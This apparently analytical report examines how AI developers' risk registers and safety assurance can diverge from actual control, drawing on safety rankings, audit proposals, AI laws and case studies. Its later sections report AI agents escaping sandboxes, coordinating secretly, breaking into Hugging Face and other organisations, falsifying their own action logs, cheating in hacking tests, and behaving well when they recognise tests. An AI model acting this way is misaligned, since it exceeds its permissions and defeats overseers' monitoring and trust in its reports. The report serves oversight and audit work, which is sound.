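The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence, including model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven experts used this evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, to grade nine companies in six areas. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades overall and in the two areas closest to risk registers and assurance:

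| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute's recommendations are more informative about control than the letters are. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear to the institute which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, so a test could reveal a dangerous ability without obliging the company to act.

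The grades are harder to check than the scores in the 65-criteria study. Each expert chose how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages. A reader can't tell whether a C means that the panel agreed or that half of it gave a B and half a D. Some grades also depend partly on where the company is based. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

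The two rankings place Meta and Google DeepMind in different orders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework makes firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while the wording of Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute's panel also looked at the companies' research and model cards, and put Google DeepMind well ahead. A board should prefer the scores in the 65-criteria study for judging what a company has promised, and the panel's grades for a rough view of its conduct.

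Outside readers can spot a weakened promise particularly easily, by comparing the old text with the new. The institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. It is harder to judge whether a change was justified. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

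### GuideLight's grades for internal control

GuideLight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, examined only how well five developers could contain a model that tried to get around human control. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, GuideLight used public material to assess how the companies log and monitor their systems' internal work, and whether they stop a system after repeated violations, use independent auditors and have a containment plan. Such a plan sets out which of the model's access rights staff would revoke, who could keep working with it and when staff would have to shut it down completely.

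OpenAI did best. Anthropic and Meta did worst and also got the lowest grades for publishing a containment plan. Steven Adler, GuideLight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised by how little the companies say about what they would do after a serious loss of control.

Anthropic's result is compatible with its first place in the other two rankings, because a company can describe its evaluations and committees in detail and publish almost nothing about emergencies. An overall grade would hide this gap, which may matter more than the grade to someone responsible for the loss-of-control entry in a register.

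### Controls that companies don't publish

Google replied that GuideLight's report left out some of the company's safety measures. This objection applies to every assessment based on published documents. Stelling and colleagues partly accept it, acknowledging that a company with strong private practices and a brief framework could score lower than one with weaker practices and a longer framework.

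But the companies' answers to GuideLight did little to settle the matter. Google did not say whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say and referred to its existing system for assessing risk. OpenAI was more specific. It said it had a procedure for restricting access, pausing work and shutting a model down, and had used that procedure.

A low grade should therefore count as evidence that a company hasn't shown a control to the public, but only as weak evidence that the control is missing. A company has reasons to keep a control secret. Publishing the details could help an attacker, and Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Inc. Russia that a company could be sued for false advertising if it broke an overly specific public promise. Neither reason prevents a company from confirming that a plan exists or showing it to an outsider in confidence.

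NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* includes a different objection from Mistral, that the Future of Life Institute's criteria do not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That is a fair point about some controls, since a developer can't suspend the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer. But a developer of open models can still publish a framework and test for dangerous abilities. It arguably needs to test more carefully, because it can't recall a model after release. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey, so four of the nine companies passed up an easy chance to mention controls that the panel might have missed.

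### Testing models and safeguards

Organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can test a model directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that such assessments can confirm a developer's own evaluations and add complementary expertise and perspectives. A developer's need for outside assessment depends partly on how close the model is to a danger threshold and how much expertise the developer already has.

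Suppose an outside team repeats the imaginary developer's test of its refusals, classifiers and monitoring. In the company's own test, 8 of 100 skilled attackers got past all three. In the outside test, 12 of 50 do. If the true rate were 8%, about four of the 50 would be expected to succeed, and 12 or more would succeed in fewer than one such test in a thousand. The outside attackers are probably more skilled or have found a better technique. Either way, the company should raise its estimate of the miss rate. At 24%, the residual risk rises from about 0.06% a year to 0.19%, nearly twice the tolerance, and the company should stop the restricted release until it has improved its controls.

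Even an excellent test of the model would still not show the outsiders whether the company's customer checks keep criminals out. A company normally gives its evaluators access to the model, while a real attacker would have to deceive the accounts team to get it.

Developers also keep a lot of control over these tests. In the 65-criteria study, no company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its plans for testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it will have third parties test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and good enough testing is available. All 12 companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A bad result might still lead the developer to fix the problem, but the public can't infer much from the absence of bad reports, because none of the frameworks would prevent a company from withholding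 one.

Companies' practice may be better than these promises. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. That supports the companies' complaint that their frameworks understate what they do. It is also a reason for companies to commit firmly to outside testing, since they can quietly drop a voluntary practice when a launch is late.

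### Reviewing internal documents

An outsider who sees internal documents can examine controls that never appear in a model's answers. How much this adds depends on whether the company hands over the evidence or mostly describes it, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

A third-party compliance review checks only whether a company follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues sorted the information a reviewer can use into the same four types that internal auditors use. According to Gomez and colleagues, if a company withholds technical material such as logs and model weights, a reviewer can't give assurance about the model and can give only weaker assurance about the systems around it.

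The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that policy, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards for the chief executive and another senior officer, who shared their decisions with the board. A reviewer could confirm that each report reached the right people before the launch, but checking whether its conclusions were correct would be outside the review. G42's framework also commits the company to annual external compliance audits, and it goes further in one respect by committing the company to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments of abilities and safeguards.

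A compliance review can only be as demanding as the framework it checks against. If the imaginary developer's framework stated that "the company screens customers who seek advanced cyber functions", the company would pass, because its accounts team does screen them. If the framework stated that "the company tests its customer checks every quarter and suspends access if they miss more than 15% of attackers", the reviewer would quickly find that the company doesn't run this test. None of the 12 frameworks in the 65-criteria study has a proper numerical standard for misuse safeguards, so a reviewer is unlikely to catch a safeguard that runs as described but performs badly.

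### Levels of audit

"Independently audited" could mean that someone spent a week reading policies or several months working with the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, distinguishes levels of assurance and ties the depth of access to the level an audit is meant to provide. At the higher levels, auditors will probably need more than a model's answers. They may need its weights, its internal signals as it works and the raw scores it uses to choose each word. They may also need to modify the model, for instance by training it further, which could reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

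The proposal also covers the company's records, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, logs of decisions and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Some of these would take far less work to examine than a model. The imaginary developer's assurance map, for example, lists "None" as the last test of its customer checks. An auditor reading that page would notice within minutes that no test was recorded, which a team of expert hackers could easily miss even with months of access to the model.

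*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this access, especially at the higher levels, could lead to the leak, theft or sabotage of trade secrets or assets important to national security. An internal risk assessment is also sensitive, but nobody can use it to run the model, as they could with a copy of the weights. So it makes sense for an auditor to start with the records and ask for the weights only to answer questions the records leave open.

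Clear levels would also help people who read the results. If a company announced that it had passed an audit, a customer or regulator could look up how much the auditor had seen. They would still need to know which controls the audit covered, because deep access to a model doesn't help much if the weak control is elsewhere.

### What the laws require

So far, every outside check has depended on a company's consent or on what it chooses to publish. Laws can change that, although many of the new legal duties concern disclosure.

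| Measure | When it applies | What companies must do | Outside tests of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on risks from internal use | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Substantially the same | None required |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance | The European Commission can evaluate a model |
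| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing binding; companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Depends on the companies keeping their promise |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The state can then use what it learns to write better rules. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois (SB 315) have taken up similar approaches.

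Verification is much less developed. California officials still have to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. *Trust but Verify* also says that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until then, SB 53 will mainly show whether a company has published the right documents. An official who read the imaginary developer's framework would learn that it screens customers, as any other reader could.

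The European Commission has stronger powers. If the information a developer provides isn't enough, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's Code of Practice also sets criteria for the contents of a signatory's framework, so a company has less freedom to satisfy the Code with a vague framework.

It is too early to say how well this works. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, Europe's top AI company, last, and notes the contrast with Europe's lead in AI regulation. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the ranking can't show whether those powers have had any effect.

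Inc. Russia reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to build and maintain a technical means of shutting their models down in an emergency. An inspector could test that control by asking the company to use it.

### Fines and vague promises

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The imaginary developer's chief product officer might well treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense if delaying a launch would cost more, but a $600 million fine would be a matter for the board.

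The size of the Californian fine is probably less of a problem than what triggers it. A company is fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, which now matters in practice because OpenAI faces an allegation that it breached SB 53. xAI's framework, for example, says the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The company could leave a dangerous system running without clearly violating that sentence.

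An earlier draft of xAI's framework had numerical capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability. Stelling and colleagues don't claim to know why xAI removed the thresholds, but keeping them would have created a legal risk under a law that punishes broken promises.

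Li's warning about lawsuits for false advertising supports the same conclusion. More precise frameworks make it easier for outsiders to find failures, and each failure they find harms the company, so companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. A regulator could correct this by making a vague framework itself a violation of a minimum standard, such as a numerical limit for each important safeguard and a deadline for testing it.

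### Rules that outsiders cannot read

A check is of little use to the public if nobody knows what it involves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Large companies had read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. Secrecy may be reasonable for the details of a test, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, but it is harder to justify for the standard. If the government announced that a model had passed its review, an outsider couldn't tell whether officials had attacked the safeguards or only read a summary of them.

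Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, according to the Associated Press. The accord's promise of an external auditor goes beyond SB 53, but it has no legal force. Its value will depend on which controls the auditors can test and whether they can publish a bad result.

### The supply of auditors

Even a strict law needs people who can carry out the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework for the United States, argues that the proposal's main requirements rely on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods for severe risks, ways to measure loss of control and a system of certified assessors. Building these would take years, but the proposal covers the work in single sentences. If a legal duty takes effect before there are qualified auditors,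 companies will either be unable to comply or will comply through weak audits that look official.

People with the right knowledge also move between the organisations involved. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a young field and spread expertise to places that need it, but they also make it harder to find an auditor who has never worked for the company being audited or one of its competitors.

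Some of the checks could start now, because they need no new science. An auditor could run the test that the imaginary developer never ran on its customer checks, using 200 fictitious security firms instead of 100. If 20 passed, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 14%, just inside the company's limit. The auditor would need convincing paperwork and a regulator willing to order the test, but no access to the model.

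## How recorded control comes to differ from actual control

Suppose the auditor submits applications from 200 fictitious security firms and 60 get through. The imaginary developer's customer checks would then miss about 30% of attackers, twice what the developer can accept, and its residual risk would be 0.19% a year. Its register would still list the checks as "Working". This could happen without anyone lying, since the accounts team may believe its checks work, and whoever filled in the register may have copied what the team told them.

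Recorded control is what the register lists as in place, and actual control is what is in place and working. Some companies lower their ratings on purpose, but ordinary record-keeping habits can also make recorded control differ from actual control.

### A policy recorded as a control

A policy reduces risk only when people follow it. Confusion between having a policy and following it often starts when someone has to fill in the register's controls column. A patching policy is easy to cite there because it has a title and a version number. The entry then survives review because a reviewer who asks for evidence receives the policy, which is genuine but doesn't show whether anyone has patched the systems. A better check is to sample the systems the policy covers and see whether anyone has patched them.

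Equifax, the credit reporting company, had a patching policy in 2017. On 7 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, disclosed a critical flaw and released a fix. Two days later, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people and told anyone responsible for Struts to install the fix within 48 hours. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), nobody installed it on the web portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers got in through the portal on 13 May, about nine weeks after the deadline, and had access for 76 days. They found unencrypted passwords, which let them into 48 other databases. The breach affected 148 million people.

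Two further controls should have caught the mistake. The security team scanned for vulnerable systems about a week after the disclosure, but the scan missed the portal. Equifax also had a device for inspecting the portal's network traffic, but it had been inactive for 19 months because its security certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. A register that listed patching, scanning and traffic inspection would have shown three controls for the portal when none of them was protecting it.

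An internal audit in 2015 had already found that Equifax relied on an "honor system" for patching and had no complete inventory of its systems. The company never did a follow-up audit. Without a complete inventory, the security team couldn't tell which machines ran Struts, so it depended on the right person reading the email and acting on it. The House Oversight Committee blames unclear lines of authority for an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out. Equifax fired a senior vice president for not forwarding the alert, although hundreds of other people had received it.

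The committee's Republican staff wrote the report, and Equifax disputed some of its points, as Nextgov's *'Culture of cybersecurity complacency' blamed for 2017 Equifax hack* (2018) notes. But Equifax's former chief executive had told Congress a year earlier that staff did not apply the fix and that the scans did not find the flaw, so the dispute doesn't affect the main point that Equifax left the flaw unpatched despite its policy.

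### A planned measure counted as a working one

Many controls enter a register as planned actions, such as "install a probe by January". Someone shortening the register for a board paper may then list "probe on internal activity" as a safeguard, which makes a planned control look like a working one. The error is hard to spot because engineers are building the probe, and their progress reports may all be accurate. Asking for the date the control first ran, and for one thing it has caught, would quickly reveal the error.

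Unfinished analysis can be mistaken for finished work in the same way. On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had ignited on a very hot air duct. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that evidence unavailable to the first investigators suggested that the fuel came from an overflow.

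In the years before the crash, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was meant to find dangers like this one, but the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard around the duct, H73, was in both groups.

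At the handover in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which the review considered plainly wrong. The record then looked complete, although nobody had properly assessed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft in 2006.

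The Nimrod safety case left a possible catastrophic fire unassessed, which would have been a serious failure even if XV230 had landed safely. The project's own records listed the open hazards, so anyone who counted them before signing would have seen that the work was unfinished. BAE Systems replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but the safety case was inadequate whatever caused the accident.

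### A control that covers fewer systems than its entry implies

The imaginary developer's register lists its misuse classifiers as "working on all customer traffic". That may be accurate, but a busy director could easily remember it as "working". Frontier AI makes this mistake more likely because a developer runs the same model in several places with different settings, as the imaginary company does:

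| Where the model runs | Misuse classifiers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat product | On | On |
| Programming interface for business customers | On | On |
| Cyber evaluations | Off, so that testers can measure the model's full ability | Only of the final results |
| Internal use by staff | Off | Logs kept but rarely read |

Each setting has a sensible reason, and the team that chose it knows about it. But someone outside the team may mistake a control on the product for a control on the model. An exemption can also outlast its reason, or a new product can launch by a route that nobody connected to the classifiers. One such gap at Anthropic contained 133 million unfiltered exchanges with contractors.

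A small gap in coverage can matter more than its size suggests. If the classifiers miss 10% of attackers on the routes they cover, and 5% of attackers happen to use a route they don't cover, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. But attackers look for gaps, and once they learn of an open route they can use, the miss rate could approach 100%, even though the classifiers still process 95% of the traffic.

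To find the gap, someone has to start from a list of every place the model runs, not from the classifiers' own logs. Equifax had no such list for its software. External assurance is unlikely to make up for a missing list at an AI developer because, according to Gomez and colleagues, it largely excludes risks from using a model internally before its release.

### A system that changes after the test

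A test result can become outdated even if nobody changes the control. The imaginary developer last tested its monitoring in March, on an older model. The monitoring software may be unchanged, but the new model may write attack code in a style that the software doesn't recognise. Nobody would naturally think to reopen the entry, because the monitoring team hasn't changed anything and a different team changed the model.

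The Nimrod's long safety record had a similar weakness. The RAF hurriedly added in-flight refuelling to the aircraft during the Falklands War of 1982, and made the change permanent in 1989. If fuel overflowed during in-flight refuelling, as was likely according to the review, flights before 1982 were no evidence about that danger. People who relied on "it has flown for 30 years" were counting those flights too as tests of the aircraft as it was in 2004.

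Frontier models change much faster than aircraft, with a major release every few months. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold each year, and add that auditing may not be feasible for unreleased models that a company revises rapidly. Comparing the version in the test report with the version now running would show whether the model has changed since the test, but finding out whether jailbreaks have improved would require attacking the safeguards again.

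### A test that differs from real use

Equifax's security scan gave a clean result while the portal was vulnerable. A good test has to reach the thing it is testing. This is unusually difficult for frontier AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with. A developer might test refusals in a chat window and then sell the model to a company that connects it to a code editor and lets it work for hours.

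A difference between a control's test results and its performance in actual use goes unnoticed because testers tend to use conditions they can set up easily, and the register records the score without those conditions. Replaying a sample of real tasks through the test, or running the test inside the actual product, would show whether the result carries over.

Frontier AI adds a complication that valves and web portals don't have. Some models, as the International AI Safety Report warned, behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real situations, recognises a fraction *r* of tests and behaves well in all the tests it recognises. The testers will then see misbehaviour at the rate

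(1 − *r*) × *p*

If the model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, the testers will see a rate of only 1%. More tests of the same kind won't correct this. Normally, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 80% of them, only 600 were informative, and they support a claim of no better than 0.5%. If it recognised all of them, the company has learned nothing about how the model behaves in real use.

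The company seldom knows *r*. It can search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In autumn 2026, Thezvi observed that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, which is a reason to treat counts of these remarks as a minimum.

In OpenAI's September 2026 results, Astra never cheated in simulated hacking tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 56%. If Astra were as inclined to cheat as Sol but refrained whenever it recognised a test, recognising half the tests would have lowered its rate only to about 28%. To reach zero, it would have had to recognise nearly all of them, which is possible in principle. The result is therefore good evidence of improvement but weak evidence that Astra's real rate is zero.

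A model's ability to recognize tests limits assurance most for controls that depend on the model's behavior, such as trained refusals or a second copy of the model used as a monitor. It doesn't affect customer checks, because the model isn't involved in them.

### An operator who is the only source of evidence

The people who run a control know the most about it and are easy to ask, which is how the accounts team's estimate of a 10% miss rate got into the imaginary developer's register. The estimate then gains credibility as it moves up the company. The risk team copies it into an assessment, the chief risk officer quotes the assessment to the board, and the minutes record the figure. A director who looks for confirmation will find four documents with the same figure, all based on one team's opinion of its own work.

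Equifax's honor system also relied on the people responsible for patching to confirm that they had done it. Adding an independent reviewer helps only if the reviewer looks at something other than the operator's account. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, but its approval added no assurance because it hadn't checked the work. Tracing a claim back to its source exposes such an entry by showing whether the claim rests on an observation or on somebody's opinion.

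### Why so much checking can miss the gap

Sociologists have long observed that organisations' formal rules and daily work diverge. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to. A risk committee, for example, makes a company look responsible to regulators and investors whether or not it reduces any risk. If the structure interferes with the work, the organisation can keep both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It then avoids close inspection, which might reveal the separation, and relies on confidence and good faith instead.

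The theory explains why a developer might publish a careful safety framework and leave its customer checks untested. But Meyer and Rowan contrast the organisations it describes with ones shaped mainly by the demands of technical production, and an AI developer is partly both. Customers complain within hours if its model is slow, but years may pass without any complaint if its defence against a rare catastrophe is broken. Decoupling is therefore more likely in a developer's work on preventing catastrophes than in its work on model performance.

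*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, distinguishes the claim that organisations become more alike from the claim that their formal structure becomes disconnected from their production work. The distinction matters for AI because safety frameworks share many features, and this similarity can't show whether staff follow them. Auditors also can't use the theory to identify which recorded controls aren't followed in practice. A structure adopted for appearances can start to affect how people work if the company hires safety staff who take the job seriously.

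In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An auditor of this kind would confirm that Equifax had a patching policy, an alert procedure and a scanning team. Power's argument has limits, because auditors can't inspect every server, and checking the system is often the only affordable way to cover a large company. Equifax's 2015 audit did look past the paperwork and found the problem, but the company failed to follow it up.

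Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, look at single activities instead of whole organisations. An activity is "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. People must also believe that the activity provides new information. A safety poster doesn't qualify, because people don't expect to learn anything from putting one up, and neither does a test that nobody ran. Rae and Alexander stress that many major accidents followed plenty of safety work. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA spent heavily on finding safety problems but was very reluctant to believe that it had any.

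A short calculation shows what separates a blind check from an informative one. Suppose a director thinks there is an 80% chance that the customer checks work. A review of the written procedure would give a good result whether they work or not, so a good result should leave the director at 80%. Now suppose a test with fictitious applicants gives a good result 95% of the time if the checks work and 10% of the time if they don't. After a good result, the chance that they work is

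(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

If the document review also makes the director feel 97% sure, the extra 17 percentage points are false assurance. An auditor can apply the same reasoning without numbers by asking, before the check begins, how its result would differ if the control were broken.

Rae and Alexander's approach has its own difficulties. They identify blind activities by the absence of any change in an organisation's beliefs, but a good test of a sound control might also leave beliefs unchanged. They drew on four major accidents, and acknowledge that warnings are much more obvious in hindsight. They also have to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, since no one can distinguish an honest mistake from negligence by actions alone. That assumption would fit the engineers who trusted Equifax's scan better than it fits the Nimrod handover.

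### When an out-of-date entry becomes misleading

A risk manager could fairly object that a register is a summary. It can't list every setting of every classifier, and by the time anyone reads an entry, something will have changed. If the company updated the register after every change, its safety staff would have little time for other work. A reader who wants the details can ask the control's owner.

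A register entry is misleading when its difference from reality would change a decision and nothing in the entry warns the reader. Most differences do not meet both conditions. The imaginary developer's old monitoring test is not misleading, because the assurance map shows its date and a new result would hardly affect the release. The word "Working" beside the customer checks is misleading, because a director who saw only the register would have no reason to ask whether anyone had tested the checks.

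The tolerable lag depends on the margin for error and the speed of change. When customer checks miss 10% of attackers, the refusals, classifiers and monitoring can together miss at most 12.5% before the residual risk exceeds the tolerance. In September they missed 8%. If new jailbreaks raised that figure by a hypothetical one percentage point a month, the September result would support the release for four and a half months, but a major new model could use up the margin in a day.

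Whether a difference between recorded and actual control counts as lag also depends on what people know. On 10 March 2017, an Equifax record showing the company's patching as under control would have been premature, because the 48-hour patching deadline had not yet passed. By May the record would have been false, though the person keeping it may have believed it. Once a manager learns that a control isn't running and leaves the entry unchanged, the company can no longer call the difference lag.

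## Cases from AI developers in 2026

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that an AI agent, a model working through a long task with software tools, had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI began stopping the tests involved on 19 July, after other agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For almost eight weeks, people inside OpenAI had evidence that its isolation of models was failing, while its published framework still listed that isolation as a safeguard.

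### What OpenAI's framework promised

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." In other words, models run in closed environments, and their outgoing network traffic (egress) is restricted unless someone makes an exception.

It is unclear which environments this sentence covers. An ordinary reader would take it to apply wherever OpenAI runs a frontier model, because it states no limit and the same list of security measures covers the weights of unreleased models. But a lawyer could argue that most of the activity fell outside the framework. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. The sentence is also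 in the row on insider threats, next to staff screening and training, so OpenAI may have written it with a disloyal employee in mind rather than a model that tries to get out.

The sentence was literally true. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that each run had its own closed environment, that these tests had no direct internet access, and that the rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. A reviewer who checked only that the sandbox existed would have approved the entry.

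OpenAI's claim about monitoring is harder to defend. The framework's security section describes environments as "continuously monitored". OpenAI's monitoring of network activity in its research environment did produce several alerts, but the software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not run on these tests.

### The eight weeks before containment

The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

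| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access | A team noticed at about this time, but the tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down a shared software service | Took the service offline, blocked some routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
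| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | Began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack |

The alert of 27 June led staff to investigate, and they correctly identified the test and the unauthorised message board the agents were using. They let the test continue, and eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. A register that rated only the company's ability to detect such activity could fairly have described that control as "working", but its residual risk rating would have been far too low.

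Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI (2026) credits its security team with finding the activity inside OpenAI. On OpenAI's timeline, the internal alert came first, and the two investigations were then connected by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead says that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. In both versions, Hugging Face announced the attack publicly at least three days before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

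Outside investigators confirmed much of what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, although all of them were meant to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work with.

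The investigators had much less evidence about OpenAI's controls. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to 7–13 July. The investigators give the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope, so the investigators can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why the June alert led to so little action. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

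In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases they saw were small, but the finding should worry auditors in particular, because logs are normally among the best evidence that an automated control works. If an agent can alter its log, someone has to check the log against a separate record that the agent can't reach.

### Safeguards missing from internal use

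OpenAI left its public safeguards off these tests to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove filters but not monitors, because software that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a human has no obvious effect on the model's score unless the human stops the run.

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and in most internal coding work by agents. A risk register entry reading "reasoning monitors: working" would have been accurate for much of the company's internal use, but not for a test designed to produce working attacks.

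OpenAI later estimated how much the missing safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make models over a hundred times less likely to attack nearby infrastructure. OpenAI also reports that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This result may overstate how well the monitor would catch a new attack, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident. The alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it, and the company had two weeks' warning in June but didn't stop the test.

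Anthropic had a similar gap. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that the models ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the gap may have lasted more than three months. Anthropic found the breaches itself, and has since added the classifier that blocks escape attempts and resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's sandbox was in place but failed, whereas Anthropic's tests were misconfigured from the start, so someone might have caught the mistake by comparing the settings with the test plan before the first run.

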